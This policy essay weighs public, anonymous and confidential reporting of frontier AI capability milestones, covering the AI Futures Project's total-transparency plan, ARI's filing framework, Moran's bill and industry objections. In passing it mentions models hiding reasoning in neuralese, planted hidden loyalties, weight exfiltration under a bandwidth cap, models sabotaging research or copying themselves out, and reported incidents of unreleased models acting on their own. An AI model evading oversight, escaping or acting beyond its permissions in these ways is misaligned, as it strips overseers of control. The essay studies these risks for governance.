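Ball and Kokotajlo's option of leaving out the company's name would reduce the burden of disclosure on the developer and make an announcement less useful as advertising. The UK's AI Security Institute has shown that a government body can publish news in this form. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that the institute that year tested the first model able to complete expert-level cyber tasks, which typically require more than ten years of human experience. The report does not name the model, and says its aim is to illustrate trends rather than compare developers.

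Anonymity was easier in the British report than it would be in a milestone report. It focused on models that companies had already released and drew on tests of more than 30 systems over two years. If a report on an unreleased model came out promptly, readers would be able to narrow the developer down to the handful of companies at the frontier.

Suppose three companies could plausibly have reached the milestone. Each rival knows that it did not reach the milestone itself, so a random guess between the other two would be right half the time. A rumour, an unusual hiring spree or a truthful denial from the other rival could settle the question. More generally, if *k* companies are equally plausible, a rival's guess is right with probability 1/(*k* − 1).

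The wording of the announcement could also identify the company. Developers' own safety plans set the thresholds that trigger disclosure, and the plans use different terms. Ball's example, "A model has reached ASL-3", would identify Anthropic, so the institute would have to describe each threshold in neutral language. Even then, a later system card might describe the same capability and reveal the source.

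The company might still remain anonymous for a few weeks, at least to the general public, and for some milestones that would do little harm. A hospital can use the warning to protect its computers without knowing whose model is dangerous. The name matters much more for automated AI research, because Congress would need to know whom to question and researchers would need to know whose safety case to examine. Anonymity also conflicts with the companion measures, because a company can hardly publish a safety case for an internal model while the announcement of that model's abilities remains anonymous.

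## The case for making nearly all AI research public

A milestone report shows people what a model can do, but it doesn't let them check whether the model is safe, and the company keeps any advantage it gained by working in secret. Kokotajlo and his colleagues now want to change both. The AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, is a recommendation rather than a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group's "Plan A" would slow research, force AI companies to be more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries.

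The group calls the transparency part "total research transparency." The public would see nearly all frontier AI research as it happens, including algorithms, code and documentation, but not the models' weights.

### Why reports are not enough

Under Plan A, governments would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous, which algorithms to ban and whether a company's safety case is sound. If the evidence stayed secret, they would depend on advice from company insiders, whose conflicts of interest Kokotajlo had already warned about. In a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo said that if the plan failed, the most likely reason would be that regulators had approved an AI they wrongly thought was safe. If the evidence were public, academics, nonprofits and rival companies could look for the mistake first.

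The group also wants to remove the reward for secret progress. Its main example is neuralese, in which a model reasons in internal representations that people can't read, rather than in text. Many researchers would like models to keep reasoning in text, but each company has an incentive to explore neuralese in case a competitor does. If all research were public, a company could see that nobody else was trying it, and would gain little by going first because rivals could copy the result. If only auditors could see the research, the company would keep its advantage and have a motive to persuade them that neuralese was less dangerous than it sounds. Milestone reports would leave this motive in place too, because they would disclose the result but not the method.

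Publishing the training process would also make it much harder to give a model a hidden loyalty to its developer or to a president. Kokotajlo compares publishing it to putting ingredient labels on food, which let outsiders check a company's claim that its product is healthy.

He did not trust ordinary auditors, but his co-authors were less convinced that full transparency was necessary. He told 80,000 Hours that some of them thought it would be nice to have but that more ordinary auditing would probably be enough.

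### Two kinds of data centre

The plan separates the data centres that serve customers from those that develop new models. An inference data centre runs only approved models. Anyone can send it requests, but only verified model outputs can leave, and most ordinary use stays private. Training runs and experiments take place in research data centres, which companies still own. American and Chinese auditors and monitoring devices ensure that each company logs its activity there.

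The logs and files go into three databases:

- A closed internal database holds the weights, the models' internal activity, some training data and some training settings. Nobody can look at its contents directly, including the company's own researchers.
- An open internal database holds everything else, such as code, prompts and the models' written reasoning. People can query it, but they can't connect to it directly from outside the data centre.
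- An open public database records everything that enters or leaves the research data centre, including what researchers do there and what members of the public ask to see.

Someone outside the company could ask an AI to search the internal database and write a report on a topic such as a new training method. The report would appear in the public database. Outsiders could also buy computing time in the research data centre and experiment on partly trained models, with the same access as the company's researchers.

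To stop anyone from smuggling out the weights, the plan caps outgoing information at about 1 megabyte per second and auctions the capacity. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that with such a limit the weights would be too big to leave through the cable. That seems a little too strong, because a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 million megabytes and could be sent in about 23 days at the full rate. But a thief would have to outbid everyone else for that whole time while the system copied each byte to a public record, so the theft would be conspicuous unless the thief managed to disguise the data.

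AI systems that do AI research would also have to run inside the research data centres. The public could therefore watch AI research being automated, without waiting for a company to announce a superhuman coder.

### The alternatives and how much they would leak

The group compared total research transparency with three other regimes. It also guessed what fraction of algorithmic progress would leak under the first three regimes.

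| Regime | What leaves the research data centre | New training runs | Estimated leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Nearly everything except weights and some data | Yes | About 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Weights for the inference data centres, redacted auditors' reports, and the researchers themselves | Yes | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Weights for the inference data centres; researchers and auditors stay on site and can't communicate with anyone outside | Yes | About 14% |
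| Shutdown | Nothing, because large-scale AI research stops | No | No new algorithms to leak |

These are very rough guesses. The group says its members are not security experts and would like experts to make their own forecasts. The first figure is below 100% partly because some progress consists of large datasets, which are harder to pass on than an idea. The second is high because researchers can remember an algorithm when they go home.

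Filtering probably protects more than the guesses suggest. By those guesses, going from filtered to total transparency raises the leak by only 20 percentage points, but they leave out timing. A secret that leaves in a researcher's memory may take months to reach a rival, whereas total transparency would publish it almost at once.

The group still prefers total transparency because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects. Under filtered transparency, the public would depend on a small number of auditors to notice what mattered. Kokotajlo also worries that if auditors came once a month, a company could wait for them to leave and then do as it liked until the next visit.

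Milestone reporting most resembles filtered transparency with heavy redaction. The auditors' reports would cover current capabilities, and if the two governments redacted everything else, the public would learn little more than that a model had reached a certain level.

### What an evaluator could not ask

Ajeya Cotra of METR writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence about the limited access she had while preparing METR's Frontier Risk Report. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta answered questions for the report about the risk of losing control of their models, but METR had to justify each question in advance by its connection to that risk. It could ask whether a company used neuralese, and all four said they did not. It couldn't ask a company to describe its training process in detail, which might have revealed something METR had not thought of. A friend of Cotra's compared this to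 checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the companies' answers, and the companies could redact what they liked. For months, only a tiny group at METR could discuss all the information behind the report. When they could talk to more people, they learned of considerations they had missed.

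Cotra concludes that total research transparency would make it far easier to work out good rules and check whether companies follow them. She also thinks it would be very hard to achieve, because it would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property and give up much of the American lead over China. She expects a more limited system built on third-party auditing, which is the kind of work her own organisation, METR, does. Her view is more credible because she ranks her organisation's approach second best.

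A dangerous development that nobody anticipated may not trigger a milestone report, because someone has to choose the milestones in advance, just as METR had to choose its questions.

### Objections to publishing everything

The plan depends on an agreement between the United States and China. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, objects that the two countries could settle disputes over what to ban only by having their leaders bargain and threaten each other. It also doubts that China would want such an invasive deal, since China is only about eight months behind in AI and ahead in many other industries. One of the plan's authors replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the current situation, and invited proposals for a better structure.

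The technology is not ready either. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the project's own assessment, core work on inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. Kokotajlo answers that inspectors could already visit data centres and check that the chips are off. Such visits would verify a pause but would not make research public. He estimates that a crash programme to build the transparent data centres would take 6 to 18 months.

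Covert projects would benefit from the published research. In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 on continual learning, which would let a model learn on the job. Companies and nonprofits around the world notice, and the two governments eventually agree to a ban. Any covert project could have read the same results before the ban. If someone published a method that needed little computing power, no later agreement could make it secret again.

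Kokotajlo replies that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres, so a covert project would have very little. He argues that if such a project could still reach superintelligence in two years, the leading companies could get there in months without a deal, which would make the present race even more dangerous. This is a good argument for restricting the large data centres but a weaker one for publishing the research, because a deal with filtered transparency could restrict the same data centres and leak less.

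Companies would also lose much of their reason to invest in better algorithms. The group sees this as a benefit because it wants algorithms to improve more slowly, though someone who expects those algorithms to bring medical or economic gains soon would see it as a drawback. Companies would keep some incentive, since they could profit from a new method before rivals copied it. They could also shift their spending towards the training data that stays in the closed database. The group concedes that companies might avoid research that makes them look bad, such as tests for misbehaviour, if they could not hide the results.

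The AI policy researcher Séb Krier objected that Plan A would let an elite decide which research is permissible. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* concedes that American and Chinese regulators would coordinate to ban the most dangerous kinds of research, but says the evidence behind each ban would be public. Officials would still have that power, but people could see whether they were using it reasonably.

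Plan A's authors put the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that total research transparency was probably the plan's least likely part. He would be very happy with independent auditors who could verify companies' answers for themselves.

### The nine-month rule

In August 2026, a week after the employees' open letter, the group turned to what the United States could do alone. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* contains four tentative options, which the group worked out in less than a week:

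- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones
- minimum shares of computing power for outside customers (perhaps 70%) and for safety research that companies publish (perhaps 25%)
- a limit on which models companies may use for AI research
- a maximum level of risk, which outside assessors would estimate for each company

The group thinks the last option is best in principle but hardest to carry out well, and recommends choosing only one of the middle two.

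Under the limit on models, a model could conduct or assist AI research only after a set number of months, perhaps nine, had passed since it finished training. In the AI 2027 scenario, a nine-month rule would have prevented OpenBrain from using its superhuman coder for research until December 2027, when superintelligence arrives in the darker ending.

A company could still sell the new model during those nine months, and would have good reason to, since it couldn't use the model for its most valuable internal work. The group therefore expects the public to get models before AI researchers do, whereas researchers now get them first. The rule would also be a small burden if AI speeds up research only slightly, so sceptics of a fast takeoff might accept it.

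The proposal does not list the required declarations, but a company would at least have to tell auditors which models it has, when each finished training and which ones it uses for research. The auditors would also need to see what the models do, to judge whether it counts as AI research. If the government capped capability instead of age, which the group suggests as an alternative, the company would also have to share test results for its internal models. The company would not have to announce any of this publicly.

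The training date could be hard to determine because companies keep modifying their internal systems. If every update restarted the nine months, a company could hardly maintain the models its researchers use, but if no update did, it could train an old model into a much stronger one. Regulators would need to decide how much additional training makes a model count as new.

In its domestic plan, which is far less open than Plan A, the AI Futures Project asks for publication mainly of safety research. It thinks publishing all research would be less desirable for the United States alone than within an international deal, though this depends on whether Chinese companies would steal the algorithms anyway.

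### A first step or a substitute

Milestone reporting fits the August proposal well. The AI Futures Project is confident that the government should pace development aggressively from roughly the automated coder onward, but it warns that more dangerous milestones may already have passed by the time people agree a company has reached that point. Prompt reports would shorten that delay. Auditors checking these reports would need access to internal models and test results, much as they would under the nine-month rule, so a reporting system could build the staff and experience that the stricter rule requires.

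Total research transparency is much further away than milestone reporting. It would need new data centres and a deal with China, and milestone reports would do little to bring about either. They would also be a poor substitute, because they supply almost none of the evidence outsiders need to judge a safety case. A company might point to its reports as proof that it was already transparent enough. Plan A gives itself at most a one-in-five chance, so a reporting duty has to be worth having even if nothing more ambitious follows.

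## The case for reporting to government in confidence

A report that only officials read can contain much more than a public announcement, and if the channel is secure, rivals learn nothing from it. Suppose an unreleased model finds a new way into hospital computers. The company can tell the public little more than that the model is good at hacking, but it can give officials the flaw itself, the test results and access to the model. Officials can then get hospitals to fix the flaw before an attacker finds it. They can also do things the public can't, such as protecting the model's weights from foreign spies or negotiating with China.

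*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues more broadly that policymakers could write better-targeted rules if developers reported safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. Supporters of confidential reporting mainly want the government to get the sensitive part of that information.

### Time to prepare

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) recommends that developers "rapidly disclose to their home governments" any potentially catastrophic risk that emerges or grows because of AI-accelerated research. The paper grew out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, and its authors include researchers at Chinese universities and Western safety organisations.

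Safety measures can fall behind fast-changing capabilities, a problem called adaptation lag. Society's defences depend on how long the government has between hearing of a dangerous capability and malicious or careless people getting it. A confidential report gives the government earlier warning and, if nothing leaks, doesn't speed up the capability's spread. A public report alerts more defenders but may also speed up the spread, if it helps others catch up. This difference is probably the best argument for confidentiality. The argument is stronger for weapons and hacking than for automated research, because officials know roughly what defences to prepare against an attack.

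The recommendation is also narrower than a milestone rule. It applies by the time AI agents can reach catastrophic capabilities quickly (within a year, say), with less than 100 times the computing power that frontier developers use for training and with help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. Clymer and colleagues, who call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action," also set a lower one, at which a company would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. They don't recommend reporting at that threshold. A company could therefore automate most of its research and have nothing to disclose unless it had also noticed a catastrophic risk.

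If AI developers reported to their home governments, American companies would tell Washington and Chinese companies would tell Beijing. Neither government would learn more about the other's companies, so the reports would do little to calm a race between them.

### The ARI framework

The most detailed plan for a confidential channel is *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published in August 2026. It would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The rules would apply to internal use as well as to released models.

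Each developer would publish a safety framework covering five areas of risk, including automated AI research. For each area, the framework would have to specify when the company notifies federal authorities. This amounts to a duty to report milestones, although each company would define what triggers a report and the regulator would hold it to minimum standards.

Automated research would also have its own reporting programme. ARI argues that automated research can speed up every other danger until regulators can't update their standards fast enough, and that human oversight shrinks as automation grows. ARI also wants the government to collect evidence on whether automated research leads to runaway acceleration or stalls. Companies currently hold that evidence and have reasons to keep it private.

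Under ARI's proposal, companies would file a report every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change in how automated their research is. ARI modeled these reports on the 10-Q and 8-K forms that public companies file with the US securities regulator. The filings would rely on figures an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work. Companies' own estimates, such as how many hours of human research their AI replaces, would only supplement those figures. Companies would also report how much of the AI's output people examine, and whether reviewers have the time, information and authority to stop a bad result before it feeds into further research.

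The share of computing power measures the amount of work AI does but not its quality. A company could replace a mediocre research agent with a superhuman coder and keep the share at 40%. The filing on material changes might catch this, depending on how the regulator defines "material". ARI leaves the measurement rules to the regulator.

ARI also leaves open which agency would receive the filings, though it gives the Department of Commerce as an example, and several agencies could share the work. The filings would be confidential and exempt from freedom of information requests. The public would get an annual report that combines the companies' data, and summaries of only the information on safety, evaluation and oversight, which ARI considers less commercially sensitive. In the AI 2027 scenario, superintelligence arrives nine months after the superhuman coder, so an annual report might not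 reveal the coder until after superintelligence had arrived.

A developer would face penalties for knowingly false statements or for failing to keep the required records, though ARI doesn't suggest amounts. A truthful disclosure would not by itself lead to penalties, nor would errors the developer found and corrected in good faith. If a filing raised questions, the regulator could examine the company itself or send an accredited private verifier. A standing oversight team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, would examine each developer's safety practices whether or not its filings raised questions.

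In an emergency, senior officials could order a halt to a model's development, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Confidential reporting has an advantage over a public announcement because the people who read the report could check it and act on it within days.

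In September, ARI (2026) and its allies wrote to Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into what unreleased models could do. ARI's plan would give the regulator most of that insight, but it has no provision for sending the filings to Congress.

### Milestones in Moran's bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in June, covers milestones despite its name. A developer would have seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce once it knew, or reasonably believed, that something reportable had happened. The list includes three kinds of capability:

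- helping with serious cyberattacks
- helping people build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- speeding up or automating advanced AI research

It also includes attempts by a model to evade human control, theft of weights, and near misses in which only luck prevented harm. The Commerce Department could add categories by regulation. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, likewise puts "dangerous capabilities" ahead of security breaches and safety incidents. LawAI, a research group on AI law, points out that the state laws, by contrast, mostly require reporting only after actual harm has occurred.

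A capability for cyberattacks or weapons becomes reportable if it could create serious risks, even if nobody has used it. The test for automated research is harder to meet. The "when unprompted" condition may exempt ordinary internal use. The developer must also know or reasonably believe that the development could have serious implications for national security or public safety, so a company that saw automated research as an engineering advance could decide it had nothing to report. Commerce could close both gaps by regulation.

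Commerce could share the reports with other agencies, including intelligence agencies. If a report showed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, Commerce would have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours. The 30-day deadline for other cases refers only to supplemental reports. Under a literal reading, an ordinary milestone report might never reach Congress unless the company later sent more information.

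The Commerce Department could inspect records, issue subpoenas and fine a company up to $2 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted separately. A company that hid a milestone for 90 days could be fined up to $180 million.

The bill also bars federal, state and local bodies from using the information in a report to regulate the company or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. A broad exception lets officials use the information to prevent or respond to a risk to national security or public safety. But if a company reported that it had automated its research, officials who wanted to regulate it on that basis would first have to argue that the exception applied. Under ARI's plan, what officials learn could lead to stricter reporting duties and inform the next set of safety standards. Companies would therefore have more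 reason to be frank under Moran's bill, though officials could do less with what they learned.

### The 2024 Commerce proposal

The US government tried to set up a regular, confidential reporting channel. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies notify it each quarter if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would have had to do the same. The bureau would then have sent questions on topics such as training, the security of the model weights and the results of safety tests, and the company would have had 30 days to answer.

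The reporting requirement was based on computing power rather than capability. The bureau would therefore have heard about a large training run before it began, and a milestone report can't give that advance notice. But a company that made a sudden leap in capability through better algorithms would not have had to file an extra report at that point.

The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government survey industry for national defence purposes, and on an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule. A new president can end a reporting duty that depends on an executive order, which is a good reason to prefer a statute.

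### How officials have used early access

The Trump administration later set up a looser, voluntary early-access scheme through Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which the consultancy ML Strategies summarises. By mid-July the administration had gone beyond giving advice and was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as Constantin reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026). ARI complained in August that the government was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria".

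Officials who learned about models early did act on what they knew, which lends some support to confidential reporting. But nobody had told outsiders the criteria, so they could not tell whether the officials were acting on good evidence.

In September, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. An official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British institute. By October 11 the administration had reversed its position, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cites the Telegraph.

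The reason for the request was sensible, and the restriction seems to have been short. Still, the British institute is one of the few public bodies that can test such models well, and the White House could keep models from it just by asking. The public learned about the request from journalists.

A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report rogue behaviour by their models and correct it immediately. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, traces this first action to an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). They also plan a reporting system for breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). These requirements cover incidents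 rather than capability milestones. At its first official meeting, on October 15, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules, and Trump has described the accord that AI executives signed in September as "morally binding".

Later that month, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, contrasted ARI's disclosure proposal with the task force's work and said the proposal would give Washington a closer look at AI's role in developing new models.

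Cryptography provides the best recent example of why some details should stay confidential. OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about weaknesses their models had found. According to a summary on the news site Digg, The New York Times reported in early December that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on December 5, announced no pause. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

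Publishing a weakness before anyone can fix it would help attackers, so the companies were right to tell the government first. But secrecy may not last. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues for careful disclosure but warns that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. If the report about the NSA is accurate, the agency received findings in confidence and then tried to decide who could do further research.

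A confidential channel also makes it hard to tell whether companies use it. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing software, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* suggests that legal uncertainty about what companies must report may be part of the reason.

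Defining what must be reported can take years. The United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 and four years later still had no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). The institute also warns that a deadline for federal testing means little if the testers lack the staff to meet it. Milestone reports would likewise be of little use if nobody had time to read them. A single office holding every company's filings would also be an obvious target for spies.

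### The danger of telling only the executive branch

People who want public reports reply that confidential ones would concentrate power in the executive branch. Kokotajlo argued that even company leaders with bad intentions would have reason to involve the White House, so requiring them to inform it might not restrain them much. The concern became more concrete in 2026, when an administration used its early knowledge of new models to decide who could have them.

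In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the AI Futures Project's blog, Marsh argues that if the US government is heavily involved in an AI race, leaders could more easily claim that they need exclusive access to models for strategic reasons and that transparency would slow the country down. Those claims would make it easier for them to gather power.

Marsh also gives reasons not to exaggerate the danger. In his view, much of the risk comes from company leaders acting in secret, and the United States is still fairly resistant to coups. Confidential reporting would at least end the companies' monopoly on the information and move some power from a few executives to a few officials, who answer to voters but also command the army and the police. That seems better than letting only the companies know, as long as someone outside the executive branch can check what officials do with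 the information.

### A committee of Congress

Marsh proposes a Joint Select Committee on AGI, a small group of members from both houses with its own specialist staff. Over perhaps two years, it would investigate what AI companies are doing and how the country should prepare for very fast progress. It could subpoena company leaders, including for confidential information. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, also wants a joint select committee, because it considers the threat from automated research urgent.

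Congress has members with many different values, and it doesn't change direction all at once when a new president arrives. Marsh thinks existing committees are too large and busy for this work, and that few of their members know enough about AI. The committee he describes would conduct investigations rather than receive milestone reports, but it could easily do both. A law could require companies to send each report to the committee and the regulator at the same time, so the White House could not decide whether Congress heard about a milestone.

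Moran's bill names eight majority-party leaders or committee chairs and the two minority leaders. When the President's party controls both houses, only the minority leaders would come from the opposition. A joint committee with equal numbers from each party would be a better check.

Still, Congress could not use a confidential report to mobilise voters, and it moves slowly. The committee would be useful mainly because some of the President's opponents would know what the executive branch knew and could call company leaders to testify.

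### A public summary with confidential detail

The other compromise is to make only some of the information public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies publish a report on their internal models and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. It sorts the information into four categories.

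| Category | Examples of what companies would disclose | What could stay confidential |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on tests relevant to AI research | Detailed allocation of computing power |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction | Where the company uses them in its training process; how much autonomy they have there |
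| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, stress tests and results of tests for misaligned behaviour | Details that would help someone evade a safeguard |
| Governance | Banned uses, rules for staff and plans for responding to dangerous behaviour | Which employees have access; details of audits |

Some information could become public after a delay. A company might tell regulators immediately that an internal model belongs to a new model family, and tell the public a little later.

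Charnock and colleagues define an internal model as any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. This closes the loophole in definitions that cover only unreleased models. Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly.

They also single out four disclosures as especially useful and relatively undemanding for companies. One is a broad account of how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models. If an internal model had started doing most of the company's research unaided, an honest account would come close to a milestone announcement.

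The weak point of Charnock and colleagues' proposal is that, for now, companies would decide what to publish and what to report privately. A company could report its most important milestone confidentially and publish only its staff policies. ARI's plan has a similar problem: it requires public summaries on safety and oversight but keeps the figures on automation confidential. A law could fix this by requiring the public summary to name any listed milestone the company had reached, while leaving the evidence and methods to the private report. The joint statement on cryptography did roughly this without any legal duty. It disclosed that AI had found new weaknesses, while the companies restricted access to the weaknesses themselves.

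## The case against a milestone mandate

A summer 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have given large developers 15 days to tell the state attorney general that a model had reached a dangerous-capability threshold "for the first time". Each developer would have defined the thresholds in its own safety protocol. The Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected to the milestone requirement in an August letter opposing the bill. Lawmakers had dropped it by the September 5 version.

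The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists many concessions to opponents in the later version, including a narrower definition of reportable incidents. CSIS found a similar pattern across the states, where the most demanding AI bills failed and modest ones that matched what companies already did became law. Opponents worried about costs, trade secrets and helping rivals, but they also made arguments about safety and evidence that apply to almost any milestone duty.

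### Whether the danger lies in released products

The Business Software Alliance wants lawmakers to regulate high-risk uses of AI instead of the models. The same model might support critical infrastructure or suggest a recipe, and a large business customer can often manage the risks better than an individual. If the danger depends on the use, it is odd to regulate a capability that no customer can use.

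Release is also a convenient moment to require disclosure. The company has finished its main tests and is already writing a system card, and nobody can dispute the date. If internal models are only a month or two ahead of public ones, each system card also gives outsiders a fair idea of what the internal models can do.

METR disagrees in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Someone inside the company could secretly misuse a model, or the model could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's computers, all before a pre-release test took place. METR points out that people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology must take strong security measures from an early stage. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good example of the problem, because unreleased OpenAI models carried it out.

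The argument about products is strong for harms that need many users, such as bad medical advice, but weak for automated AI research, which companies do internally. A disclosure duty tied to release could even backfire, since a company could avoid it by keeping the model internal.

### Thresholds that go out of date

Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) argues that rigid government standards would be "especially counterproductive" because evaluation methods become outdated within months. It proposes that developers publish a safety framework and a system card for each model at deployment, and that the law forbid them to lie about following the framework. It does not mention models that stay in-house.

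Anthropic's later proposals support its point that disclosure rules written into law can become outdated. In July 2025 it wanted safety frameworks to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and harms from misaligned autonomous models. Eleven months later its list of catastrophic risks also included cyberattacks and automated research. A statute that copied the first list would have left out automated research, the milestone that most worries the AI Futures Project.

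This is a good reason not to fix the milestones in a statute, but lawmakers could let an agency revise them, as Moran's bill would. They could also rely on the developers' own thresholds, as the dropped California provision did. That would weaken another of the Business Software Alliance's complaints, that the bill's definition of a dangerous capability was too vague to measure. The complaint was partly fair, because the definition included the ability to "assist in" a cyberattack, which almost any good coding model has. But a company can hardly object that a threshold it wrote itself is unmeasurable. It could, however, write a threshold its models would take years to reach.

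A list of milestones might also give false reassurance. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that rules for only the largest models could make the public feel safer than it was, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet made a similar objection to SB 53, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. People could likewise assume that nobody had reached a milestone because nobody had reported it. This worry seems smaller for automated research at the frontier, which takes a lot of computing power, than for a specialised biology model.

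### Findings that may be wrong

The three trade groups also complained that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days of discovering an incident. They added that researchers often disagree about what counts as a risk. The Business Software Alliance asked whether the 15 days would start when a company suspects, reasonably believes or confirms that an incident has happened. It expected companies to report too much and to take staff away from safety work to do so.

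Capability tests could produce many false alarms even if they were fairly accurate. Suppose one in ten internal models has crossed a threshold, and a test gives the right answer nine times out of ten. Out of 100 models, the test would correctly flag nine and wrongly flag another nine, so half of the reports would be mistaken. People might stop believing a company's reports after it had to retract a few.

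Companies can reduce this problem by repeating the test before they report, though that takes time, and by reporting their uncertainty. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, quoted in the Assembly committee's July 2025 analysis, said the model had passed an "early warning" threshold for cyberattacks and that revisions in the next few months might reach the critical level. SB 53 lets developers amend an incident report when they learn more, and a milestone law could allow the same. A confidential report is also much easier to correct than a public one, so uncertainty is partly a reason to report confidentially first.

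### Alarm and advertising

Announcing a milestone might frighten officials into bad policy. In April 2026 Anthropic said it would not release its Mythos model to the public for now, because tests had shown that it could find and exploit security flaws across the digital economy. The White House then reportedly considered mandatory government vetting of AI models. *White House AI vetting proposal is bad policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, attributes this reversal partly to concerns about Mythos and argues that vetting would do little for security and harm innovation and competition.

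AEI objects to the vetting, not to Anthropic's announcement. Still, someone who shares its view of vetting has reason to worry about a law that would produce more such announcements. But it is hard to defend leaving officials ignorant of a serious hacking capability so that they won't overreact. Routine reports might also cause less alarm than an occasional dramatic one.

Companies could also use milestone reports as advertising. A company seeking investors or recruits would be glad to announce, with the law's apparent backing, that its model can do the work of a top researcher. But companies can already exaggerate their progress, and under a voluntary system they can also keep quiet about milestones that would invite regulation. A mandate with common definitions and penalties for false statements would make both harder. SB 53 would do little to prevent exaggeration. Its ban on misleading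 statements covers only catastrophic risk and compliance with the company's framework, so a company that overstated how much of its research was automated might not violate it.

### An incentive not to test

A more troubling objection from economic theory is that companies required to disclose what they find may choose to look for less. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model a firm that can pay to learn how much harm its product causes. This information is worth less to the firm under a mandatory rule, because it must publish both good and bad results, whereas under a voluntary rule it publishes the good ones and hides the bad.

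In their notation, *h* is the expected harm from the product, π(*h*) is the firm's profit when customers know *h*, and E is the average over the possible values of *h*. With mandatory disclosure, learning *h* is worth E[π(*h*)] − π(E[*h*]) to the firm, the average profit with the information minus the profit without it. The firm runs the test only if the test costs no more than that.

Suppose a test is equally likely to produce a good result, which would raise a firm's profit by $10 million, or a bad one, which would lower it by $8 million. If the firm must publish either result, the test is worth $1 million to it. If it can hide the bad result, and customers don't infer anything from its silence, the test is worth $5 million. If the test costs $3 million, the firm would run it only if disclosure were voluntary.

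Polinsky and Shavell find that firms learn more about their products when disclosure is voluntary, even if customers grow suspicious of silence. Society can be better off as a result, because more good news reaches customers. That benefit mostly disappears for an unreleased AI model, which has no customers. The public also needs to hear about dangerous capabilities, which are the kind of result firms in their analysis would hide.

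A mandate would probably discourage testing for some milestones more than others. Testing whether a model can help with biological weapons earns a company little, so a company might well do less of it under a mandate. A company that is trying to automate its research has to know how well the automation works, whatever the reporting rules are, though it could avoid writing a formal assessment.

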